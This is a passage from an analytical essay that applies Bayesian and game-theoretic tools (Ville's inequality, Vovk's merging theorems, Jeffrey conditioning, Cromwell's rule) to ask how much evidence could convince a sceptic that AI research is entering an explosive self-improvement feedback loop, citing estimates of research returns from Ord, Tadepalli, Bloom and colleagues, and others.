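The result of linear pooling also depends on the order in which people hear other opinions. Someone at 40% who averages with a colleague at 80%, then with another at 20%, ends at 40%. If they hear the second colleague first, they end at 55%. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that the order in which a person reads two newspaper columns shouldn't matter, and that this strongly favours a rule other than averaging. That rule, sometimes called "upco", multiplies the two people's odds. Combining 40% with 80% gives 73%, and the order no longer matters. In a related paper, they note that upco is in certain cases equivalent to conditioning on the evidence behind the other person's opinion. Upco therefore cannot raise a prior of zero.

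A sceptic who uses Bayes' rule to update on the open-minded observer's confidence will stay at zero. Taking a linear average of the group's probabilities would move the sceptic, but only because of who is in the group, not because of anything that happened in AI research.

The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested a more cautious way to form a consensus, which Stewart and Nielsen develop. The group keeps every possible weighted average of its members' probabilities and suspends judgement between them until evidence narrows the range. The theorem that guarantees narrowing requires the members to agree about which events have probability zero. If the sceptic starts at one in a million, the range runs from there to 50%. It widens to 0.04%–99.8% after ten fast doublings, but after twenty both ends are almost at 100%. If the sceptic starts at zero, the lower end stays at zero while the upper end rises,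 so the same evidence widens the range permanently.

### Betting against the sceptic

Bets can test a prior of zero without relying on anyone else's prior. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the length of each wait at odds the sceptic considers fair. If the gambler divides all the money among the possible waits in proportion to their probabilities under the feedback law, each wait multiplies the capital by its likelihood ratio. After n waits, the capital in dollars equals the likelihood ratio for the whole record.

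The earlier limit on the chance of being converted by mistake therefore applies to the capital. It is a case of an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, and betting gives a short proof. If the bets are fair, the gambler's expected capital is never more than $1, even if the gambler may stop at any moment. Let the gambler stop on reaching 1/d. The chance of getting there, multiplied by 1/d, cannot exceed 1, so

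P(the capital ever reaches 1/d) ≤ d

After ten doublings on the feedback schedule, the capital is about $450. Under the sceptic's model, the probability that it would ever get that high was at most 0.22%. The check on the last five waits has no such guarantee, so a sceptic who repeated it after every improvement would reject a true model far more often than the stated 2.2%.

The gambler above had to know which rival to back. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, shows that two gamblers can do without that knowledge. One bets against each forecaster, and both spread their money according to the geometric average of the two forecasts, rescaled. After n observations, however they turn out, their capitals satisfy

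K₁ · K₂ = 1 / (product of the overlaps)²

The overlaps, from Kakutani's theorem, measure how similar two forecasts of the next observation are. If the forecasters keep disagreeing, the product of the overlaps goes to zero and at least one gambler becomes rich. The table below gives the numbers for the steady-growth and feedback laws. Its last two columns assume that every wait has exactly the average length for the feedback law.

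| Improvements seen | K₁ · K₂ on any record | Larger capital is at least | Capital against the steady forecaster | Capital against the feedback forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | $1.30 | $2.00 | $0.86 |
| 10 | 94 | $9.70 | $205 | $0.46 |
| 15 | 1.5 million | $1,240 | $8 million | $0.19 |
| 20 | 16 trillion | $4 million | $210 trillion | $0.08 |

The gambler who faces the steady forecaster has $205 after ten improvements, compared with $450 from betting only on feedback. The gambler gives up that $245 in exchange for a guarantee that covers both outcomes. If the ten improvements had instead come exactly 4.5 months apart, the same strategy would have left about $830,000 against the feedback forecaster and a hundredth of a cent against the steady one. A sceptic who was unsure of the steady rate would adjust the odds as data came in, so the gambler's capital would grow more slowly.

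The formula covers only forecasts of the next observation, but Vovk's theorem about forecasts of the entire future uses the same idea. Under that theorem, two forecasters must converge unless a gambler can discredit one of them. Whenever the two long-range forecasts differ by more than some fixed amount, the gambler finds a finite stretch of the future over which they differ nearly as much. The gambler then buys tickets on how that stretch will turn out, in proportion to the geometric average, and holds them until it is over. Each round multiplies the geometric mean of the two capitals by more than a fixed factor above 1, so the mean grows without limit if the forecasts differ by that much infinitely often.

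The betting result covers cases where the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* gives the example of two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. One gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second zero, and the other does the reverse. Neither measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, but the betting result still holds. Unlike the formula for single observations, it gives no numbers, so a gambler cannot use it to work out how long to wait.

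A dogmatic sceptic can still blame any losses to a gambler on bad luck. But the sceptic can choose a small number d, such as 0.001, and agree in advance to give up the zero prior if a gambler who starts with $1 ever reaches $1/d. By Ville's inequality, if the steady-growth model is right, the probability of giving up the prior by mistake is at most d, or one in a thousand in this example. A gambler who bet everything on the feedback law would reach $1,000 after the eleventh doubling if the doublings came on the average schedule.

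### When the evidence is itself uncertain

All these methods assume that everyone knows what the record contains. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that remains in doubt. Suppose a sceptic with a small prior reads that AI progress doubled in a month, and comes to think it 80% likely that the doubling was real. If the sceptic's probability for feedback is 2% given a real doubling and 0.5% given a measurement error, Jeffrey's rule averages the two:

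0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%

A sceptic whose prior is zero has zero in both places and gets zero again.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, finds that whether opinions merge under this rule depends on how uncertain evidence affects different people. In a *hard* shift, the evidence gives both observers the same new probability, whatever they thought before. For example, both might become 80% sure that the doubling was real. Huttegger proves a version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for hard shifts. It still requires absolute continuity and some further conditions, such as that observers must not expect their own probabilities to drift in a predictable direction. Opinions then merge and settle down, but not necessarily at certainty, so two observers could agree forever that something is 80% likely.

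In a *soft* shift, the evidence instead multiplies each observer's odds by the same factor, so where they end up depends on where they started. A factor of 4 moves one observer from 20% to 50% and another from 80% to 94%. Huttegger shows that merging generally fails in this case. Suppose a long series of reports about AI progress, each weaker than the one before, multiplies the odds by 4 in total. The two observers will settle at 50% and 94%, although they have seen the same reports and neither has ruled anything out.

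Uncertain evidence also weakens the betting argument, because the gamblers need something to settle the bets. Vovk extends his theorem to this setting, but only for forecasters who come to agree about every finite stretch of the record. Without that condition, two forecasters could each repeat their own forecast every month, so ticket prices would never change and neither forecaster would lose money.

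## Would acceleration point to a feedback loop or to something else?

If the record of AI progress rules out steady growth, the probability that steady growth loses moves to the other explanations, and explosive feedback is only one of them. In the calculations so far, the sceptic has mostly compared one steady-growth law with one feedback law, so any evidence against steady growth automatically favoured feedback. A sceptic who considers more explanations can give up steady growth almost entirely and still think feedback very unlikely.

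A sceptic might assign a probability of 90% to steady growth, 6% to a one-off step up in the growth rate, 3.9% to faster growth in outside inputs such as computing power and spending, and 0.1% to explosive feedback. Suppose a year of unusually fast progress follows, and that such a year is 50 times as probable under a step or faster-growing inputs as under steady growth, and 60 times as probable under feedback. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its relative likelihood and divides each product by their sum, 5.91.

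| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 90% | 1 | 0.900 | 15.2% |
| One-off step | 6% | 50 | 3.000 | 50.8% |
| Outside inputs | 3.9% | 50 | 1.950 | 33.0% |
| Explosive feedback | 0.1% | 60 | 0.060 | 1.0% |

The feedback hypothesis predicted the year's data better than any rival, but the sceptic still ends up giving it only about 1%. Its odds against steady growth rose 60-fold, from 1:900 to 1:15, but its odds against all the rivals combined rose only about tenfold. An open-minded observer who starts with feedback at 50%, and splits the rest among the rivals in the same proportions as the sceptic, ends at 91%. Both now think steady growth is probably over, but they disagree more than before about the reason.

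A second identical year would barely raise a sceptic's probability of feedback. A sceptic who considered only steady growth and feedback would put 78% on feedback after two such years. With all four hypotheses, the sceptic would put only 1.4% on it and would need 26 such years to pass 50%, because each year multiplies the odds of feedback against the step and input hypotheses by only 1.2. The ln(1/p) rule holds when only two hypotheses compete. When there are more, how fast the sceptic is persuaded depends on how far feedback's predictions differ from those of its closest rival.

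This example may be too generous to the rivals, because "outside inputs" can explain almost any record if nobody says in advance which inputs are growing and how fast. Such a flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over many possible records, which makes each one less probable, so a relative likelihood of 50 may be far too high. The same applies to feedback when its strength and starting date are unknown. People have to specify all four hypotheses before the data arrive to compare them fairly.

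### What else could speed up the record

**A one-off step** could also cause acceleration. Someone finds a better training method, and progress continues at a faster but constant rate. Later years would then not keep repeating the ratios in the table, because feedback predicts further acceleration and a step does not. The earlier record of ten doublings, which arrive exactly on the average feedback schedule, is about 450 times more probable under feedback than under steady growth. It is less than three times more probable under feedback than under the best-fitting step, in which the arrival rate stays at its starting value for four waits and then jumps about fivefold. With twenty doublings, the best-fitting step is a much larger jump after the eighth wait, and the record is more than 3,000 times more probable under feedback. Continued acceleration therefore refutes a single step, but this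 takes longer than refuting steady growth. A sceptic can propose two steps, or five, but each extra step needs its own date and size, which lowers the explanation's prior probability.

Acceleration could come from faster growth in training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to growing training compute. The estimate assumes that horizon growth is proportional to the sum of the yearly growth rates of algorithms (1.27) and compute (1.50), in natural logarithms. A rate of 1.50 means compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Suppose horizons double every 131 days, as they did in the period from 2023 that Tadepalli uses, and companies start to increase compute ninefold a year. The doubling time would fall to about 105 days, even if AI did no AI research.

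The two explanations can overlap, since better AI systems attract money for more compute. That is also a feedback loop, but it runs through investors rather than through AI systems doing research. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer would have to track inputs as well as results and check whether any acceleration remains after subtracting the inputs' contribution.

The early part of an S-curve can look like feedback if the S-curve is in the *logarithm* of A. For example, a new technique might bring a tenfold gain that arrives slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so that the growth rate rises until the halfway point. An ordinary S-curve in A cannot explain acceleration, because it starts out exponential and then only slows down. A plateau after the acceleration would not rule out feedback, because Ord expects a real feedback loop to run into limits and become an S-curve too.

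Errors in estimated task lengths could make AI progress appear to accelerate. METR's suite has 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more. According to Tadepalli, only five of these estimates come from timing people who completed the tasks. The others are forecasts by someone familiar with the task. If those forecasts are 50% too high, measured horizons will rise by an extra 50% as AI systems reach the long tasks. At the recent pace, it would take about eleven weeks of real progress to produce the same increase.

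### Agreeing on forecasts without agreeing on causes

Shared data may not lead two observers who start with different explanations to agree. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem, as the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) present it, covers only future events, not the mechanism behind a record. In the earlier example of the reporter who always announces heads, two explanations can survive any amount of data.

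A result that David Kendall published in 1966 gives an example closer to the dispute about AI, because it implies that two models of how improvements arrive are indistinguishable. *A Delayed Yule Process* (Dascaliuc, Michalowski and colleagues, 2016) calls Kendall's result classic work.

In the *feedback model*, improvements arrive at a rate equal to the number so far, counting one at the start, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If every improvement multiplies A by the same factor, A grows superexponentially but does not reach infinity in finite time.

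In the *outside-input model*, improvements have no effect on one another. They arrive at rate W · e^t, where t is time and W is a fixed but unknown number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For example, the rate could follow a budget that grows exponentially whatever the researchers achieve.

According to the representation given in *Gaps and interleaving of point processes* (2018), the two models assign the same probability to every possible record. The first wait is easy to check. In the feedback model, the probability of no improvement by time t is e^(−t). In the outside-input model it is e^(−W(e^t − 1)) for a given W, and averaging over W gives

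1 / (1 + (e^t − 1)) = e^(−t)

The match continues at every later moment. Suppose the count has reached n by time t. In the outside-input model, the expected value of W is then n/e^t by Bayes' rule, so the expected arrival rate is n/e^t × e^t = n, the same as in the feedback model. After each improvement, a believer in feedback raises the forecast because the improvement speeds up research, and a believer in outside inputs raises it by the same amount because the improvement is evidence that W is larger than expected. Their forecasts are identical from the first day, so the odds between the two models never change.

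The exact match depends on the distribution chosen for W. But if the sceptic used any other smooth distribution with positive density at every positive W, the likelihood ratio between the models would still converge to a finite number, so even a complete record of arrival times would not settle the question.

A different kind of data would distinguish the feedback model from the outside-input model. An observer who could see the budget would know W. Experiments would also work. If a company kept its new AI systems out of its own research for six months, the arrival rate would stay flat in the feedback model and keep climbing in the outside-input model. Freezing the budget would instead flatten the rate only in the outside-input model. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast for business as usual and still disagree about what a policy would do, which is the disagreement that matters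 for deciding whether to restrict AI research or spending on compute.

Doubts about the yardstick can also keep people from agreeing. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that long-run agreement about underlying parameters is fragile when people are even slightly unsure how signals relate to those parameters. Suppose two observers both expect a yardstick to show acceleration in 60% of months if feedback is real and in 50% if it isn't. In either case, both also allow a 1% chance that the yardstick is faulty and the share could be anything. If the share settles at 70%, both conclude that the yardstick is faulty, and their views on feedback then depend on how likely they think a faulty yardstick is to give 70% in each case. An observer who thinks 70% is equally likely in both cases returns to the prior odds. Another who thinks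 70% is three times as likely when feedback is real triples those odds. Both will expect acceleration in 70% of future months, but they will never agree about feedback.

### What the shape of a curve can reveal

Many people hope to recognise an explosion from the shape of the curve. Ord's warning that a finite stretch of data cannot settle the matter without strong assumptions follows from how long growth takes. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to go from today's level A₀ to infinity is

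t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. The integral covers every level that A has yet to reach, but we can measure only the levels reached so far. Growth that is slow now can become much faster later, and growth that is fast now can become much slower. Ord still counts returns above the threshold over some range as evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as evidence against, but he considers this evidence limited. Near the threshold, measurement error can easily hide which side the returns are on.

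In Ord's model, whether growth is singular depends largely on the generation time, or time per trip around the loop. Ord proves that growth in discrete trips is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. The size of each gain matters little. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is extremely fast but never singular, because the trip times add up to infinity. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, growth is singular.

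Suppose each trip doubles A, the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The trips add up to 60 months, so A becomes infinite at month 60. If no trip can take less than one month, A grows in exactly the same way for the first 51 months, through 18 doublings. It then doubles once a month and has doubled only 27 times by month 60. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from the first four years of data, but information about how quickly a company could possibly train and deploy a new system might help. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

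If there is a minimum generation time, as Ord thinks likely, progress would be exponential at the speed of human research, then superexponential as AI takes over the work, then exponential at a much faster rate, before finally reaching a plateau. From a distance, this looks like a one-off step. A sceptic who bet on a step and an open-minded observer who bet on feedback could both claim to have been right, unless they had agreed beforehand whether a step caused by automated research counts as feedback. It should count, because AI-driven research raises the growth rate during the transition. The label also matters less than people might expect, since, as Ord points out, each year would bring a decade of progress even if AI merely made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve.

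The observers also need to choose a measure. As the earlier comparison of a quantity with its logarithm showed, this choice often affects whether growth counts as superexponential but has much less effect on whether it is singular. According to Ord, if neither of two measures can go to infinity without the other, then either both have a singularity or neither does.

Other pairs of measures can also give conflicting results. Ord, for example, compares the average time a system works before making a mistake with the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose mistakes occur at a constant rate, and the average time between them rises from 1 hour to 10, then 100, then 1,000. The chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake then rises from 37% to 90%, 99%, and 99.9%. Even if the time between mistakes went to infinity on some date, the success rate would only reach 100%. Ord thinks METR's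 time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task in the benchmark, and a system could reach it while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

### Two routes back into research

Tadepalli splits the feedback loop into two routes. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Doing an already automated task better or with less compute therefore counts as efficiency. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as acceleration that sustains itself while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This requires both routes to improve fast enough, because each one stalls without the other.

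If AI becomes more efficient but automates no additional tasks, it becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, and the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's main calibration assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another. With that degree of substitution and half of all tasks automated, unlimited efficiency raises research output to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers could produce alone. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370 times.

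If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Suppose AI supplies as much research labour as three times the human workforce. Total output then cannot exceed four times what the humans produce alone. It reaches that limit once 75% of tasks are automated, so automating 99% adds nothing. The AI workforce grows only if efficiency gains let the same compute supply more research labour.

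Each route has its own returns ratio:

efficiency returns = λη/β  capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

λ and β are the parameters of the feedback equation. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%, and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. An explosion requires both ratios to be above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly growth eventually accelerates. (Squaring every value of A would halve η, μ and β, and no data could show which scale is right. The ratios would stay the same, so this ambiguity is harmless, unlike Kendall's.) The equations are power laws without delay, so every software intelligence explosion in this model is singular. If Ord's argument about generation time is right, there would be no singularity, but growth could still be superexponential.

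The efficiency route shows up as a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, and the capability route shows up as longer time horizons. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans can still do. The central estimates are 3.45 for the capability returns, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for the efficiency returns, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, and only the capability returns were above 1 in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence.

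Continued acceleration in time horizons would therefore be evidence about the route that already looks strong. The rate of efficiency progress is much less certain. Tadepalli's four sources estimate it at between 0.09 and 1.17 a year in logarithms. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

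The outside-inputs explanation also affects the efficiency estimate. Tadepalli divides efficiency progress of 0.92 a year by growth in research effort of 0.86 a year, the growth rate of staff at the leading companies. If research effort also includes the compute used for experiments, it has grown by about 1.15 a year, and the ratio drops from 1.07, at which the loop barely sustains itself, to 0.80, at which it fades. Tadepalli includes this larger growth figure only as the upper end of the range because the model leaves out experiment compute, and names that omission as one of the model's main limitations.

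## Can a near-zero prior on explosive feedback be justified?

If the evidence can't distinguish a feedback loop from rival explanations, a sceptic's initial odds will still matter years later, so the sceptic needs good reasons for them.

### Grounds for a low prior

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1870s. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time. Each made researchers more productive and so closed part of a feedback loop, but the growth rate did not keep rising.

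Holding growth steady also took more and more work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth drifted down, so progress per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

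Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a blunter case about AI itself. He writes that sixty years after Good's essay, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He adds that between 2020 and 2025, yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The second argument is weak because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as systems approached the top, regardless of how research was going. The sixty-year record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for almost all of that time no AI system could do AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have predicted no explosion.

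El Louadi's article also predates the most relevant evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. A sceptic can accept this, since partial automation could double the pace once without accelerating it further. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will stop there.

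The most careful sceptic, the futurist Ramez Naam, accepts in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI is already helping to improve AI. But he thinks that, on current data, the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". His prior is low but not dogmatic, since he also writes "I could be wrong" and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

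Sceptics can also point to predicted singularities that failed to arrive. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recall, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the curve had gone wrong long before it. A hyperbola with that end date, drawn through the true 1960 figure of 3 billion, gives 7.5 billion people in 2000 and 29 billion in 2020, while the real numbers were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and no one did.

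A missed date refutes the equation that produced it, but perhaps not much else. Believers in explosive AI feedback should worry about how von Foerster's loop broke. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children. That link had held for two millennia, but it failed within a generation when richer people began to have fewer children. The AI loop doesn't depend on births, because a company can copy software at will, but other links in it could fail, such as the supply of chips and data.

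### Grounds for a higher one

The steady 2% growth rate covers only the last century and a half. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the past million years, in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. More people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. A growth rate proportional to the quantity itself is the feedback equation with s equal to 1, which is more explosive than anything Li and colleagues assume for AI.

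Historians reconstructed most of the early population figures from very little evidence, so the million-year hyperbola is less certain than it looks. The economist Robin Hanson fitted the same history with a series of exponentials for foraging, farming and industry, each far faster than the last, so in his account growth jumped rather than accelerating smoothly. But neither version shows steady growth as the norm, and a sceptic who starts the data in 1870 is choosing a window as much as a believer who starts it a million years ago.

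Estimates of the returns parameter r bear more directly on AI. In the economists' equation, software quality A grows at the rate c₀ · A^(−β) · E^λ. Suppose that rate has stayed constant while research effort E was growing. Then the fall in A^(−β) must exactly cancel the rise in E^λ, which requires β · g_A = λ · g_E, where g_A and g_E are the yearly growth rates of quality and effort. Rearranging gives

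r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

So anyone who knows how fast a field improved, and how fast its research effort grew, has an estimate of r.

The figures from Bloom and his co-authors give two different answers. For the whole US economy, research effort grew by about 4% a year and productivity by a little over 1%, so r is about a third. For chips, density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so r is about 5. Chip progress did not become explosive because people, not chips, did most of the research. Full automation would remove that limit in AI, because AI systems would do the research. A sceptic who cites Bloom and his co-authors for a low r therefore has to explain why AI software should behave like the economy as a whole and not like the chip industry.

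Chan and his co-authors' estimate lies between the two. According to Dong Jing (2026), in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, they relied on studies of historical data from three subfields of AI research, with central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9. The central λ and β that Li and colleagues take from them give an r of 1.39, with a quoted 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. If AI did all the research and returns stayed at that level, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that Chan and his co-authors call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in places indirect.

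### Why sceptics distrust the estimates

Nobody measures research effort directly. For language models, some researchers have counted published papers on language processing, which leaves out effort that spills over from the rest of AI. Others, like Tadepalli, count staff at the leading companies. If a count misses part of the growth in effort, the estimate of r is too high.

The largest omission is compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the yearly growth rate of software efficiency at about 1.1 and that of research labour at about 0.85, which gives an r of 1.29. But researchers also need computers to run experiments on, and the compute grew at about 1.3. Suppose effort combines the two in the proportions Ho and Whitfill use:

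E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

Here K is compute and L is labour. With K fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This cuts the returns to labour to about a third, from 1.29 to 0.43. Counting past growth in compute as part of the historical input lowers them further, to about 0.32. Full automation would then produce a burst of progress that fades.

The standard reply is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* grants that limited compute will slow progress, but points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If doubling software efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips, then K effectively grows along with A. In the most favourable case, where every efficiency gain carries over in full, Ho and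 Whitfill's numbers give an r of 0.96, close enough to the threshold that a 5% error in one growth rate would put it above. In the least favourable case, where useful experiments must always be as large as the newest models, r stays at 0.32. Ho and Whitfill want companies to test this, for example by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing how much each team gets done.

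Naam disputes a different term. In the feedback equation, better software means more copies working at once. Naam's follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does little to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains often level off quickly. If doubling the number of copies made research only 20% faster, λ would be 0.26, and with β at 1.01, r would also be 0.26. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

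The central estimate of λ looks odd even on its own terms. In Jones's 1995 theory, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some work. Li and colleagues take a value of 1.40 from Chan and his co-authors, which implies that doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Capping λ at 1 matters less than one might expect. If past growth rates fix only the ratio of λ to β, the cap lowers β too, and r stays at 1.39. The exponent s falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the blow-up in the smooth version of the equation moves from about 17 months to 23.

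All these estimates also measure returns to research done by people and assume that the same returns will hold when AI does the research. No data yet support that assumption. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) lists other constraints that Chan and his co-authors acknowledge could slow the feedback, including scarce data and training runs that take three months or more. Long training runs support a sceptic's case less than they seem to, because a delay rules out a singularity but not superexponential growth.

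### How small can history make it?

So a sceptic has respectable grounds for thinking that r is probably below 1, but would need stronger grounds to put the chance that it isn't at one in a million.

Laplace's rule of succession starts from complete ignorance about how often an event happens and, after n years without it, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next year. After sixty years without an intelligence explosion, the probability is 1 in 62, or 1.6%, for the next year and about 14% for the next ten years. After a hundred and fifty years of steady economic growth, it is 0.7% for the next year. These figures are crude, and the sixty years were hardly fair trials. But that objection weakens the sceptic's case, because years that were not real trials can't lower the probability.

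Hanson's reading of history gives a lower number. If farming and industry were the only two great jumps in about ten thousand years, the base rate is one in 5,000 a year, or 0.2% a decade. A sceptic could defend that figure. But to justify one in a million a year solely because an event hasn't happened, the sceptic would need something like a million relevant years without it.

The rest of the justification has to come from theory, and some theories are strong enough to provide it. Physics gives very good reason to think that no quantity of interest will reach infinity on a particular date, so a near-zero prior on literal infinity is easy to justify. It is much harder to find an equally strong theoretical reason to think that r won't be 1.1 for a few years.

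### Must every possibility get something?

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that nobody should give probability 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible" that it might be mistaken. Lindley's example was that you should give some small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

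Philosophers call the strict version *regularity*, the principle that whatever is possible has positive probability. Its defenders point out that someone who gives a possible event probability zero should be willing to bet everything they own against it for no reward.

In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), Alan Hájek argues that regularity is too strong a requirement. An infinitely thin dart thrown at a line must land on some point, but there are too many points to give each a positive real probability without the total exceeding 1. Some defenders of regularity have proposed infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hájek replies that for any number system enlarged in this way, one can describe a set of possibilities so large that the system can't give each of them a positive probability.

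Hájek's dart gives the sceptic only limited support. It shows that single points on a continuum, such as the exact value r = 1.386, must get zero probability. But "r is above 1" is an interval, and the mathematics doesn't force its probability to zero. A weaker rule survives the objection, which is to give positive probability to every hypothesis that anyone could write down. There are only countably many of these, so an observer can follow the rule, for instance by halving the weight with each extra binary digit that the description needs. Under that scheme, a prior of one in a trillion corresponds to about 40 extra digits. The feedback equation is the steady-growth equation with one more parameter, and stating that parameter to two significant figures takes about seven digits, which lowers its prior by a factor of about 130 relative to steady growth. Other schemes would give other numbers,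 but it is hard to see how simplicity alone could justify a one-in-a-trillion prior on feedback.

### Tiny priors and strong evidence

A tiny positive prior satisfies Cromwell's rule, and in the earlier calculations even a sceptic with a prior of one in a trillion was eventually convinced. But those calculations assumed the record was accurate, so they left out a limit on how far an observer who doubts the record can be convinced by it.

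If there is one chance in a thousand that a systematic fault, such as badly estimated task lengths, would produce the same record that feedback would, then the data are at least a thousandth as probable without feedback as with it. The likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 1,000, however long the record runs. A sceptic who started at 1% can reach 91%, but one who started at one in a million can reach only 0.1%, and one who started at one in a trillion can reach only one in a billion. In practice, a small enough prior behaves like zero unless better measures become available. Sceptics could move further if they had several measures with independent faults. Two such measures could bring the one-in-a-million sceptic to even odds, but the one-in-a-trillion sceptic would need four.

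Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explored the extreme case in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*. A stranger claims they can save an unimaginably large number of people if you give them five dollars. Hanson had suggested that the prior probability of being in a position to affect N people should shrink in proportion to 1/N. With the stranger's N, the prior is so small that even if the stranger tears open the sky, you must still disbelieve the claim, because a hallucination is vastly more probable. Yudkowsky thought a sensible person who saw this would take the claim seriously. If so, that person's prior was never that small, even if they had said it was.

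Some people apply a version of Hanson's penalty to explosive feedback, arguing that it would make the present generation extraordinarily influential and that few generations can be. The penalty is large but finite. If it is one divided by the number of people who have ever lived, about 117 billion, it comes to roughly 10⁻¹¹. Overcoming it takes 25 nats of evidence, a little less than the sceptic with a one-in-a-trillion prior needed.

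(Small priors are not suspicious in themselves. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, and one look at the cards is enough to believe it. A careless reader would have been no more likely to report that order than any other, whereas a biased yardstick is much more likely to report acceleration than anything else.)

### When the argument might be wrong

Most tiny probabilities come out of an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which is about reports that had put the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth at next to nothing. If X is the event and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, then

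P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the probability of explosive feedback at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the sceptic would put the probability at 5%. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0005, which is one in 2,000. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the argument's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

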